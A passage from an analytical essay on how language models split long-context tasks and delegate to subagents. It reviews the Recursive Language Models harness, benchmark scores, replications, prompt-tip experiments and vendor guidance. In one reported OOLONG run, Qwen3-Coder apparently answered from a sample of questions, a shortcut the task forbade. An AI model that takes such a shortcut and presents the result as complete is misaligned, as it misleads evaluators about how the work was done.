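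Trajectories would be more direct evidence of decomposition than scores. An agent that decomposes tasks should write plans before it acts, send queries narrower than the original question, and keep a to-do list that it follows. To test whether the agent relies on the list, an experimenter could delete a step halfway through. If the agent completes the missing step anyway, either it wasn't using the list or it keeps its plan somewhere else. The experimenter should also check the harness, because some harnesses include an instruction to keep such a list, and the model may stop keeping one when that instruction is removed.

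## Recursive calls without any training for them

Claim A would be easier to believe if models could delegate sensibly in a harness they had never trained in. Zhang and colleagues' RLM harness offers one test. They ran it on existing models and explained it only in the prompt, except for two small models they trained to use it. Their experiments hold the model fixed and change the harness, so they show how well existing models can delegate, but not which part of training gave them that ability.

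### How the harness works

Suppose a user asks how many of the 40,000 messages from the earlier example are spam. The harness starts a Python session that keeps its variables from one run to the next. It stores the whole input, all 1.2 million tokens, in one variable, and adds a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply. It then runs a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

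```
session = start_python(P=user_input, ask_model=model)
history = [describe(session)]
while "Final" not in session:
    code = model(history)
    printed = session.run(code)
    history += [code, describe(printed)]
return session["Final"]
```

On the first turn, the root model sees only a description of the input: its length, a short prefix and how to read parts of it. This description stays about the same size however long the file is. The model replies with code. It might print a few messages to see how the file separates them, then write a loop that labels them in batches, as in the earlier example, and saves the labels in a list. The session runs the code, and the harness adds the code and a shortened version of its output to the history. The messages and labels stay in the session, where later code can use them. When the code assigns a value to `Final`, the harness returns that value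 and stops.

Shortening the printed output keeps the root's context window from filling up. If each turn adds $c$ tokens and the window holds $K$, the root has about $K/c$ turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, the root has 136 turns, each of which can start any number of calls. Shortening the output also largely forces the model to use variables and calls, since it cannot read the input by printing it.

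At depth 0, the session has no function for calling a model, so the root can only use code. At depth 1, it has a function that calls a plain model, which answers once. For greater depths, Zhang and colleagues add a second function, `rlm_query`, which starts another complete loop with its own Python session. In the prompt, they recommend `rlm_query` for subtasks that need their own chunking or several steps of analysis, and the plain call for tasks like summarizing or extraction. At the maximum depth, `rlm_query` becomes a plain call.

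The models had no training in this harness, but the system prompt strongly encourages sub-calls and includes worked examples that split a text into chunks and query a model on each one.

### The design it replaces

Zhang and colleagues contrast their loop with a second algorithm whose agent can also run code, search and call other models, but requests these as separate actions, one at a time. They identify three flaws in this design.

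The user's input goes straight into the root's context window, so an input that is too long must be compacted, even if the agent has excellent tools for reading other files.

The model also has to write out its answer token by token, so the answer cannot be longer than the model's output limit. In one RLM run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers. At about eight tokens per pair, a model would need over 80,000 tokens to write out the list, whereas a Python loop can build it in a fraction of a second.

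The remaining flaw, which they consider perhaps the most important, is that code cannot call a model, so the agent can only delegate in words. This is impractical for thousands of small subtasks. In the project's code repository, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the developers argue that agents in general should call subagents as functions in code rather than through structured tool requests.

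The second algorithm combines common choices and does not describe any particular product. If the user puts the input in a file, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode can read it from there, which avoids the first flaw. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested these agents that way, which is a fairer comparison.

### Results on four tasks

The main experiments used GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. GPT-5 handled the root call and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled its sub-calls, so GPT-5 was not strictly calling copies of itself.

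CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions whose answers combine facts from several of 1,000 supplied documents. In the OOLONG test, the model has to sort a long list of general-knowledge questions into six categories, such as "location" or "human being", before it can answer a question about the whole list. OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, uses the same kind of list, but the model must list every pair of users that meets some condition, such as both having asked at least one question about a place or a number. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of true pairs that the model lists with the share of listed pairs that are true.

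| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input length in tokens* | *23,000–4.2M* | *6M–11M* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, code agent | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5, code agent with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5, RLM at depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
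| GPT-5, RLM at depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM at depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Several of the scores are low only because the input did not fit in the model's context window. No model could read 6 million tokens directly, which accounts for the zeros on BrowseComp-Plus. The plain code agent scored 51.0 there because it had a search tool. Many of the CodeQA repositories were also too long, and GPT-5's score of 24.0 is about what random guessing among four choices would give.

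The two code agents and the RLM at depths 0 and 1 differ mainly in whether the input is in a variable and whether code can call a model. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 38.0 with neither, 40.0 with sub-calls only, 36.0 with the variable only and 56.5 with both. Either change alone changed the score by only 2 points, but together they added 18.5. On OOLONG-Pairs, the variable alone added 19.2 points and sub-calls alone added 3.7, but together they added 33.3.

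This makes sense given how the two code agents work. They receive the input as text in their context window, and the prompt for the plain code agent tells it to include all the data it needs in its code. To delegate labelling a question, such an agent would have to retype the question. An agent that has the input in a variable but can't make sub-calls can slice the list however it likes, but it has no practical way to get all the slices labelled. Delegation by code therefore seems to need both the variable and sub-calls.

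The differences are large, but the tests had few questions. OOLONG had 50, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and OOLONG-Pairs had only 20. A difference of 2 to 4 points between two methods on these tasks is weak evidence that one is better.

Smaller or weaker models gained less from the harness. Qwen3-8B, before the fine-tuning that produced RLM-Qwen3-8B, went from 0.0 to 24.0 on OOLONG but only from 0.1 to 4.3 on OOLONG-Pairs. Its context window held about 32,000 tokens in these tests, so the 0.0 on OOLONG again reflects an input that did not fit. Zhang and colleagues found that models without enough coding ability struggle in the harness. Another open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, improved from 30% to 38% on OOLONG, and several of its attempts ran out of output tokens while it was still reasoning.

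Cost varied widely between runs. On OOLONG, GPT-5 cost an average of $0.43 per question at depth 1 and $0.14 when answering directly. On OOLONG-Pairs, depth 1 cost $0.33, less than depth 0 ($0.69) or the code agent with sub-calls ($1.11). The median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct answer, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. The calls ran one after another, which made the harness slow.

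### How the models used the calls

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks who won a beauty pageant at a Philippine town festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 began with a keyword search of all 1,000 documents, using words from the question and some names it added itself, such as "dinengdeng", a stew not named in the question. The search found a promising passage in one document, and GPT-5 sent it to a sub-call, which returned a name. Two more calls checked the name, which was correct. The run cost about 8 cents. GPT-5 divided this task well, using code to narrow down the documents and a model to read only the relevant part.

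Qwen3-Coder often made hundreds or thousands of calls for a task on which GPT-5 made about ten, even though Zhang and colleagues had added a warning to its prompt about the cost of calls. In one OOLONG run, it had to compare how often two categories occurred among 3,182 questions. It used 382 calls in the main step, but the counting code that Zhang and colleagues print covers only the first 1,000 questions. The answer was correct, but it seems to have been an estimate from a sample, which the task had forbidden.

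A failed run on OOLONG-Pairs shows that a model can split a task well and still give a wrong answer. Qwen3-Coder labelled 787 questions in batches of 100, grouped the labels by user and generated the pairs in Python. By the end of its first step, it had stored a complete answer in a variable, and that answer was correct if the labels were. It tried to return the variable, but the harness did not accept the attempt. The model then checked its result several times, repeated the labelling five more times, and finally wrote out a different answer from memory, which was wrong.

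Some of this is a problem with the harness rather than decomposition. In the tested version, a model ends the loop by putting its answer, or the name of a variable, inside a special tag. Zhang and colleagues report that this is brittle and that models sometimes put their plan in the tag by mistake. Training would probably fix such errors, but the improvement would be in using this harness, as with the repair agents in the NVIDIA experiment.

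### How much of the input each task needs

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern in the results by how the work grows with input length. Finding one number hidden in a long text, as in the benchmark S-NIAH, takes one relevant passage however long the text is, so the work is constant, or $O(1)$. BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA are harder but also need only a fixed number of documents or files. OOLONG needs nearly every line, so the work is linear, or $O(N)$. Questions in OOLONG-Pairs concern pairs of entries, and $N$ entries form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the work is quadratic, or $O(N^2)$. Doubling the length of the list doubles the relevant text in OOLONG and makes the number of pairs in OOLONG-Pairs about four times as large.

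Without the harness, GPT-5's scores fell faster as inputs got longer on the more complex tasks, even when the input fitted easily into its context window. The RLM's scores fell more slowly. It consistently outperformed GPT-5 only on inputs longer than 16,384 tokens, so there is little reason to use it on short texts.

On constant tasks, an agent that can search has less need to delegate. OpenCode with the input in a file scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than the RLM at any depth, although it answered only four more of the 150 questions correctly than the RLM with GPT-5 at depth 1. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 with the input in a file, scored 84.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 62.0 on CodeQA, where the RLM with GPT-5 also scored 62.0. Most of Claude Code's performance came from putting the input in a file, since it scored 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 12.0 on CodeQA without one.

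Sub-calls can even make these tasks harder. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 at depth 0 and 56.0 at depth 1. A model that reads a file directly can follow a reference into another file, whereas a subagent that receives one chunk of the repository may not have the other file. However, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, reports that CodeQA has 50 questions, so the gap is five questions and could be chance.

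The ordinary agents did far worse on OOLONG-Pairs. OpenCode scored 4.8 and Claude Code 6.5, even with the input in a file. They may have delegated too little of the labelling, or labelled the list well enough but then failed to produce thousands of pairs. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. GPT-5's score of 0.1 is similarly ambiguous, because a model answering directly has to both label the questions and write out every pair.

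OOLONG-Pairs also requires only a linear amount of labelling, although its output is quadratic. Zhang and colleagues ask for a full list of pairs because a question about the number of pairs could be answered in linear time. But the failed Qwen3-Coder run shows that a model still needs to label each question only once, which took about eight calls, and that an ordinary loop can then combine the users. A harness that builds its answer in a variable helps with the long output even if the model does not delegate, which may be why GPT-5 reached 43.9 at depth 0, without any sub-calls.

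Pairs also magnify labelling errors. Suppose an agent finds a share $q$ of the users who meet the condition, and the same share of the users it selects are correct. Its recall and precision on pairs are then both about $q^2$, and so is F1. An F1 of 58.0 corresponds to $q = 0.76$. This conversion is rough, since some questions set different conditions for the two users and a single failed run can score zero, but it suggests that the sub-calls still missed a fair number of users.

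### Greater depth

With GPT-5, deeper recursion raised the OOLONG-Pairs score from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3. By the conversion above, $q$ rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

It isn't obvious why depth should help, since one loop over the list is enough to label it. Depth may help because a subagent with its own Python session can check its work. A plain call that receives 100 questions might return 98 labels and shift every later label to the wrong user, whereas a subagent could count the labels and retry. If so, the improvement would come from checking and not from a better division of the task, and a plain call followed by a check at the root might do as well. With 20 questions, some of the increase could also be chance.

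Qwen3-Coder did not benefit in this way. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to syntax errors, which appeared in far more of its runs than GPT-5's, including many that ended in a correct answer. Only the root writes code at depth 1, but with nested loops every subagent also writes code and can fail in the same way. Whether depth helps a model can therefore depend on how reliable the model is. If an answer needs ten nested loops and each fails 10% of the time, all ten succeed in only 35% of attempts, compared with 90% if each fails 1% of the time.

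This explanation does not fit all of the results. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder improved from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2, though the syntax errors should have hurt it there too. Its average scores across the four tasks were 43.2, 43.0, 41.8 and 41.5 at depths 0 to 3, a small overall decline that combines large gains and large losses. Perhaps a subagent that can search its own batch of documents helps more than the syntax errors hurt when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, but not when the task is to label a short list.

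In a follow-up, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab returned to depth 1, partly because it is directly comparable with coding agents that start subagents, and partly because they consider it just as expressive as greater depths. A root that can run loops over any slice of the input can imitate nested calls if it plans every level itself. But GPT-5's result on OOLONG-Pairs suggests that a model may not manage in practice everything it could express at depth 1.

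### An independent reproduction

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of this work with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. He tested each model by itself and in the RLM harness at depths 1 and 2, on 20 questions from S-NIAH and 20 from OOLONG.

| Model and task | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
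| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that the harness helps with complex tasks at depth 1, harms simple ones, and makes models "overthink" at depth 2. The logs contain clear examples of overthinking. In one OOLONG run at depth 2, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes labelling, tallying and comparing in long written steps, and never gave its answer in the required form. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself, including at depth 1. DeepSeek's average time on an S-NIAH question rose from 3.6 seconds without the harness to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2.

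The increase in time is too large to be chance, but the evidence that depth 2 lowers accuracy is weak. Each condition had one run of 20 questions. On OOLONG, the drop in accuracy from depth 1 to depth 2 equals one question for Kimi and less than two for DeepSeek. On S-NIAH, it equals none for Kimi and three for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's improvement from 0.0 to 42.1 on OOLONG is also misleading. Wang reports that without the harness, the model found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form the scorer requires. The harness may have improved the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. Kimi, whose answers the scorer could parse, scored 26.6 points lower with the harness.

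A faulty prompt may have caused one S-NIAH failure. The prompt asked for "all the special magic numbers for unknown mentioned in the provided text", and DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang takes this as a sign that deep recursion made the model lose track of the input. But "unknown" looks like a placeholder that a script failed to replace with the item's name. A model that reads the whole text can still notice the only hidden number, but an agent that searches by keyword has no useful keyword.

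Wang's results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues found that depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, which Wang did not test. On OOLONG itself, they also found that an open-weight model did worse at depth 2 than at depth 1, by a wider margin than Wang found.

Wang also used shorter inputs, taking the first 20 qualifying OOLONG lists of between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the original. In the logged examples, the tallies for a category are as low as 3, 4 and 5, which suggests lists of only a few dozen questions. A model can label a list that short in a single reply, so delegating brings little benefit and each extra call can introduce an error. A drop like Kimi's is expected on inputs below the length at which the RLM started to outperform GPT-5.

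### Other versions of the harness and newer models

Coding agents sometimes outperform the RLM on linear tasks. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems built on GPT-5, using 199 OOLONG questions with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. It takes three scores from an earlier study by Cao and colleagues: 59.2% for GPT-5 alone, 64.4% for the RLM and 71.8% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The paper's own harness, in which each subagent has files, code and the ability to start further subagents, scored 81.4%.

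Lumer and colleagues attribute the RLM's lower score to its inability to open files or run code. That applies only to the plain calls below the root, since the root does all its work by running code. The choice of questions may matter more. Zhang and colleagues used only the part of OOLONG that involves sorting general-knowledge questions, while Lumer and colleagues' sample also includes other material, such as spam. Searching for telltale words probably works better for identifying spam than for telling an "entity" from an "abstract concept", and Lumer and colleagues say that coding agents rely on this kind of search. Their harness may also have scored higher partly because it used more tokens, but they did not record how many it used.

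The models in all these comparisons date from 2025, as does GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. *$\pi^2$* (2026) used it to compare the RLM with fine-tuning on long-context reasoning data. The model without fine-tuning averaged 43.2 over a set of benchmarks when run in the RLM harness, about the same as the fine-tuned model without the harness (42.2). On OOLONG it scored higher, 41.6 to 33.3. Adding the harness to the fine-tuned model gave mixed results.

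There is less evidence on models from 2026. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Volt, a coding agent they built based on the RLM. They report that Volt scored higher on OOLONG than Claude Code with the same model at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens. This suggests that a stronger model can still benefit from delegation by code, though they were testing their own agent. The result is weaker evidence of whether Opus 4.6 can decompose a task by itself, because Volt provides fixed operations, such as applying a prompt to every item in a list, in place of loops the model would write. Ehrlich and Blackman accept less flexibility in exchange for a guarantee that the process will end, which would have stopped some of the runaway behavior in the earlier experiments.

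In the follow-up to the RLM paper, Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra in the original harness, at depth 1, as a reference for smaller models they were training. This reference score does not show how much the harness helps Astra. Measuring this would require running Astra both without the harness and within it, preferably at several depths, on inputs long enough for delegation to matter. Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret, because Astra may already have been trained to use subagents.

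## Whether models delegate well without advice

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt urged models to make sub-calls and showed them how to split a text. The results show that models can delegate when a prompt explains how, but not what they would do without that help. A model might be able to split a task well but rarely try, or it might split tasks it could finish faster alone.

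To measure this gap, an experimenter can add a strategy to the prompt and compare the scores:

$$\text{gain from advice} = S(m,\,h_d\text{ with strategy}) - S(m,\,h_d).$$

A large gain suggests that the model could already carry out the strategy but wasn't using it, as when GPT-5.2 improved on LongCoT-mini after the prompt gave hints. A gain near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may already follow the strategy or be unable to follow it, or the strategy may not suit the task.

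### Prime Intellect's comparison

In *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, the AI company Prime Intellect (2026) tested several models as plain models with their usual tools, in an RLM harness, and in the same harness with a few lines of tips for the type of task. Each result averages 50 runs. Prime Intellect changed the harness so that only the subagents can use tools such as web search, which keeps long search results out of the root's context window.

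One of the benchmarks, DeepDive, consists of research questions with deliberately obscure wording. One question asks for the birth date of a heart doctor who wrote about his country's military coups. It never names the country, but it mentions a college in a West African coastal city, a professor there, an elected president, and a coup on the last day of a year. The tips suggest splitting such a question into smaller ones that subagents can research independently, then combining the findings and sending out another batch if something is missing.

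Without tips, GPT-5-mini scored lower on DeepDive in the RLM harness than as a plain model. With tips, this disadvantage disappeared. Prime Intellect concludes that the model had been using the harness badly, which is reasonable, since the tips contained nothing about the answers. But the tips also repeat how to run calls in parallel and return an answer, so some of the improvement could come from clearer instructions about the harness rather than better task splitting.

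GLM 4.6 responded in the opposite way. Its DeepDive score nearly doubled in the harness without tips, but with the same tips it fell to just over half the plain model's score. When prompted to make extensive use of sub-calls, GLM 4.6 stopped doing so. Since only subagents could search the web, it presumably had to answer many questions from memory.

This rule about tools also prevents DeepDive from showing whether a model delegates at the right times. A model in this harness can search only by delegating, so its main choices are how to divide the question and what to ask. GLM 4.5 Air made many sub-calls and still scored lower than it did without the harness.

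GPT-5-mini scored significantly lower on mathematics with the RLM harness than without it, which suggests that the harness itself hurts performance. The model had Python with the same libraries in both setups, so it could have solved every problem in the same way. Poor delegation can't explain the lower score, because the model made practically no sub-calls. Prime Intellect suspects that the model is overfitted to the standard form of the Python tool.

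A second set of tips for mathematics was to use sub-calls to break down the problem and check the steps. GPT-5-mini performed worse with these tips, even when Prime Intellect raised the time limit for each piece of code from 120 to 600 seconds. The model still made few sub-calls, and it gave its subagents very little context.

On Oolong, GPT-5-mini was sometimes right not to delegate. Some questions come with every item's category labeled, and GPT-5-mini answered these perfectly using regular expressions and no sub-calls. On similar questions without the labels, it did worse in the harness than as a plain model, and worse still with tips. The tips recommend cutting the text into chunks, possibly with overlap. Overlap helps in a search, because a fact may straddle a cut, but in a count it can make two subagents count the same item, so the advice may have been wrong for these questions. On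 transcripts of role-playing games, which Prime Intellect considers the most important part of Oolong, the harness did much better than the plain model.

With 50 runs per setting, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so only the larger differences mean much. The small benefit of tips for GPT-5-mini could easily be chance. In the harness, tips cut GLM 4.6's score to little more than a quarter of its score without them, which is probably a real effect unless both scores were very low.

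Advice can also come from records of earlier attempts. SwarmExp, a method from Gao and colleagues, extracts skills, tricks and notes on the available subagent models from past trajectories and adds them to the orchestrator's prompt. They report consistent improvements on several kinds of task, which suggests that the orchestrators could improve without any change to their weights.

Prime Intellect forecasts that teaching models to manage their own context through reinforcement learning will be "the next major breakthrough" and will enable agents to solve tasks that take weeks or months. It counts very different results as support for this forecast. When tips helped GPT-5-mini, Prime Intellect took the improvement as evidence of untapped performance. When GLM 4.5 Air did worse despite making many sub-calls, it took that as another sign that training would help. It does say what would count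 against the idea for mathematics. If training a model to use sub-calls doesn't improve its math scores, mathematics may not benefit much from several agents.

GLM 4.6's result is a reasonable argument for training, because it shows that one set of tips may not suit every model. But tips also set a standard for claim B. A model that has learned to delegate should outperform the untrained model with the best tips found for it. If it only matches that score, the only benefit of training is that nobody has to write the prompt.

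### A harness without a strategy

Sandlund designed his two-tool harness to contain as little advice as possible. The system prompt contains the document's length, the size of the agent's context window, a warning that the episode ends if the conversation outgrows that window, and descriptions of the two tools. It contains nothing about when to start a subagent or how to divide a document.

Models without special training mostly used this harness badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they chose to read the whole document in one context, even when the prompt stated a limit shorter than the document. At other times they delegated the original question unchanged.

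Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better. It took its available context into account and divided the document by range, but it overcounted, and its large trees of subagents cost about $3 per question. GPT-5 in the RLM harness had cost about a seventh as much on OOLONG, though the prices and documents differed. Sandlund adds that Opus 4.6 seems to perform fairly well with an unlimited context budget, but a full comparison would have cost too much.

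Careless cuts between ranges are one possible cause of the overcounting. Suppose an agent divides a 320,000-token document into 64 pieces, and the subagents on either side of each cut both count the item there. If a tenth of the items belong to the category being counted, the total will be about six too high. OOLONG's scoring rule gives this total $0.75^6$, or 0.18 of a point, even if the subagents labelled every item correctly. A model can therefore have a mostly sensible plan and still score so low that it looks incapable of decomposition.

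Sandlund's observations are informal, and he reports no scores or delegation rates for the untrained models in his harness. In his main comparison, he instead gave GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen model the full document, because they performed better that way. The observations are useful for describing how delegation goes wrong, but they can't establish how often it does.

### A weak prior or an unfamiliar tool

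Sandlund attributes these failures to models' weak prior, or initial tendency, for dividing up a context. He argues that the RLM harness avoids this problem by relying on a much stronger prior for writing code. Pre-training and later training both include a lot of programming, where a loop over slices of a list is one of the most common patterns. A model that writes such a loop has already divided its input, even if it has never started a subagent before.

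If this is right, code should help most when a task can be split by slicing, and less when the model has to work out what the subquestions are. GPT-5-mini fits this prediction fairly well. In the RLM harness without tips, it improved on the long game transcripts but got worse on DeepDive. Zhang and colleagues' finding that weak coders struggle in the harness also fits. GLM 4.6 doesn't fit, since its DeepDive score nearly doubled without tips.

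The comparison between the two harnesses is also confounded, because Zhang and colleagues gave models both a code environment and worked examples of splitting, while Sandlund gave them neither. The better behavior in the RLM harness could come from the code, the examples or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by removing the examples from the RLM prompt and adding one sentence to Sandlund's prompt, such as "if your range does not fit in your window, give each half to a subagent". If the added sentence were enough to make GPT-5.4 divide documents well, the model's prior would be weak only in that it needs a reminder.

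Unfamiliar tools may also explain part of the failure. GPT-5-mini's loss in mathematics shows that a change of harness can lower scores even when the model doesn't need to delegate. Kimi K2.6 probably had some practice calling subagents, since its predecessor was trained to do so. If so, its poor results in Sandlund's harness suggest that the practice was tied to particular tools. Unfamiliarity with the harness might also explain why models tried to read documents that were too long for them. Commercial harnesses usually compact the text automatically, so a model that works in them rarely has to manage its own context window.

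Explanations that rely on the harness alone are hard to reconcile with Opus 4.6, which divided documents by range in the same harness as the other models, without code and without a strategy in the prompt. At least one model therefore had a usable prior for decomposition, and its main weakness was that it couldn't judge how much delegation was worthwhile.

### How newer models delegate in products

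Anthropic's advice to customers, *Prompting best practices*, describes the same weakness. It says current Claude models can recognize when a task would benefit from subagents and delegate without explicit instruction. But it warns that Opus 4.6 has "a strong predilection for subagents" and may start them to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. Sandlund saw similar behavior in a very different harness, so the overuse seems to come from the model rather than the harness.

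Among later releases, Opus 4.7 starts fewer subagents by default, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same tendency in Opus 4.8 and suggests telling the model when several subagents are desirable. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and recommends limiting delegation by instruction or with a hard cap.

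These guides give no delegation rates, but they show that Anthropic has had to ask for less delegation from one release and more from another. If each model were simply better than the last at judging when delegation helps, Anthropic would have less and less to correct. The default rate seems to be at least partly a side effect of how each model was made, separate from the model's ability to divide a task.

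Users of coding products also rarely see how a model delegates without advice. Claude Code adds its own delegation instruction for Opus 5 when a developer uses the standard system prompt. Such an instruction might explain why Opus 5 apparently didn't delegate unprompted in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, even though Anthropic describes the model as quick to delegate.

Newer models seem to need fewer instructions in general. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But Anthropic still gives users rules of thumb for delegation. Its *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends telling Claude to use subagents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three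 independent parts.

### Choosing which tasks to delegate

A model can delegate often or rarely and still delegate well, as long as it picks the right tasks. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models choose well on 166 workplace tasks, such as preparing a literature survey or managing a course. It classed 89 of the tasks as calling for subagents and 77 as ones a single agent can do efficiently. The prompts included rules for delegation, descriptions of the available subagents and worked examples, so the results show how well models apply advice. The last column below is the difference between the delegation rates on the two groups of tasks.

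| Model | Delegated when the task called for it | Delegated when it did not | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% | 26.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.3% | 59.7% | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2% | 57.1% | 26.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.1% | 50.6% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% | 30.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% | 32.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% | 11.3 |

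GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on almost every task, at about the same rate whether or not the task called for it. On the tasks it delegated, its success rate was about a quarter lower than when it worked alone. The older GPT-5.4 that Sandlund tested was reluctant to delegate. But Sol also had advice that GPT-5.4 lacked, so the difference could be due to the model or the prompt.

Kimi K3 delegated more selectively. On the tasks where it delegated, it solved 11 more than it did as a single agent, at slightly lower cost. It may have had an advantage because Ding and colleagues built their harness on Kimi-Code, which comes from K3's developer.

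Changing the subagents in the prompt can affect the delegation rate as much as changing the model. With three general roles (a planner, an explorer and a coder), DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated on 47.2% of the tasks that called for it and 9.0% of the others. With specialized roles such as "Financial-Market-Analyst", these rates rose to 83.2% and 57.1%. When Ding and colleagues kept the general roles but required the model to consult the planner first, the rates were 84.3% and 61.0%. Both changes increased delegation without making it more selective, since the gap between the rates fell from 38 points to 26 and 23, respectively. Ding and colleagues nevertheless recommend specialized roles, which scored highest of the three setups on their combined measure of delegation and results.

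Their standard for when a task calls for subagents is debatable. They looked for work that could run in parallel or would fill the main agent's context, but didn't measure whether subagents improved the result. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, emphasize how a task's steps depend on each other. They represent the task as a graph that links each step to any later step that needs it. Subagents suit the task when removing a single link would separate one part of the graph from the rest. Labelling a batch of messages is such a part, because only the final count has to pass to the main agent. In a software project, a later change may depend on many earlier decisions, and a subagent that doesn't know about them can easily break something.

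They tested three general methods for splitting tasks among agents, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On two coding benchmarks, every method scored lower than a single agent, whichever model was used. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 76.7 alone and between 67.5 and 71.5 with the three methods. On a research benchmark and a set of everyday tasks, splitting scored higher than a single agent in 9 of 12 comparisons. The methods required the models to split tasks, so the results don't measure the models' own judgment about when to split them. Given the coding scores, though, a model that declines to delegate a coding task may be making the right choice.

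Even good delegation may not lead to more correct answers. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own plan for each task, including when to start subagents and what each should do. The model followed the plans closely, delegating on 97.8% of the tasks that called for it and only 1.3% of the others. On the tasks it delegated, it finished in fewer sequential steps than a single agent, but its success rate was about the same and each success cost about 3.2 times as much.

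## How developers already train models to delegate

A commercial model that delegates is evidence for claim A only if it learned to do so from ordinary training. But Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to start subagents and give them work, and it published the method in early 2026. Other developers may have done something similar without publishing it.

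### What developers have disclosed

Chenchen Zhang, an independent researcher (not the Zhang behind the RLM), surveyed research papers and company publications up to May 4, 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Among the commercial systems in the survey, Kimi was the clearest public case of a developer training a model to orchestrate. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command center for software agents that work in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code comes with subagents and lets users define more, and Anthropic has described how sixteen copies of Claude jointly built a C compiler. Zhang found that in this material, both companies explain how their products work but do not disclose whether they used reinforcement learning to train the coordination itself.

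Companies may have trained their models to delegate without publishing how, since customers need to know how to use subagents, while a training recipe is mainly useful to competitors. Sandlund names OpenAI and Moonshot as developers that have trained multi-agent behavior, so OpenAI has probably at least hinted at such training.

The evidence that Anthropic trains its models to delegate is weaker. Its customer guides show that the models' tendency to delegate rose and fell between releases, presumably because of differences in training. Those differences may have included practice with subagents, but a penalty on long trajectories or a new mix of tasks could have had the same effect. Zhang's comparison of commercial systems covers only Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show what Google does.

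### Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning

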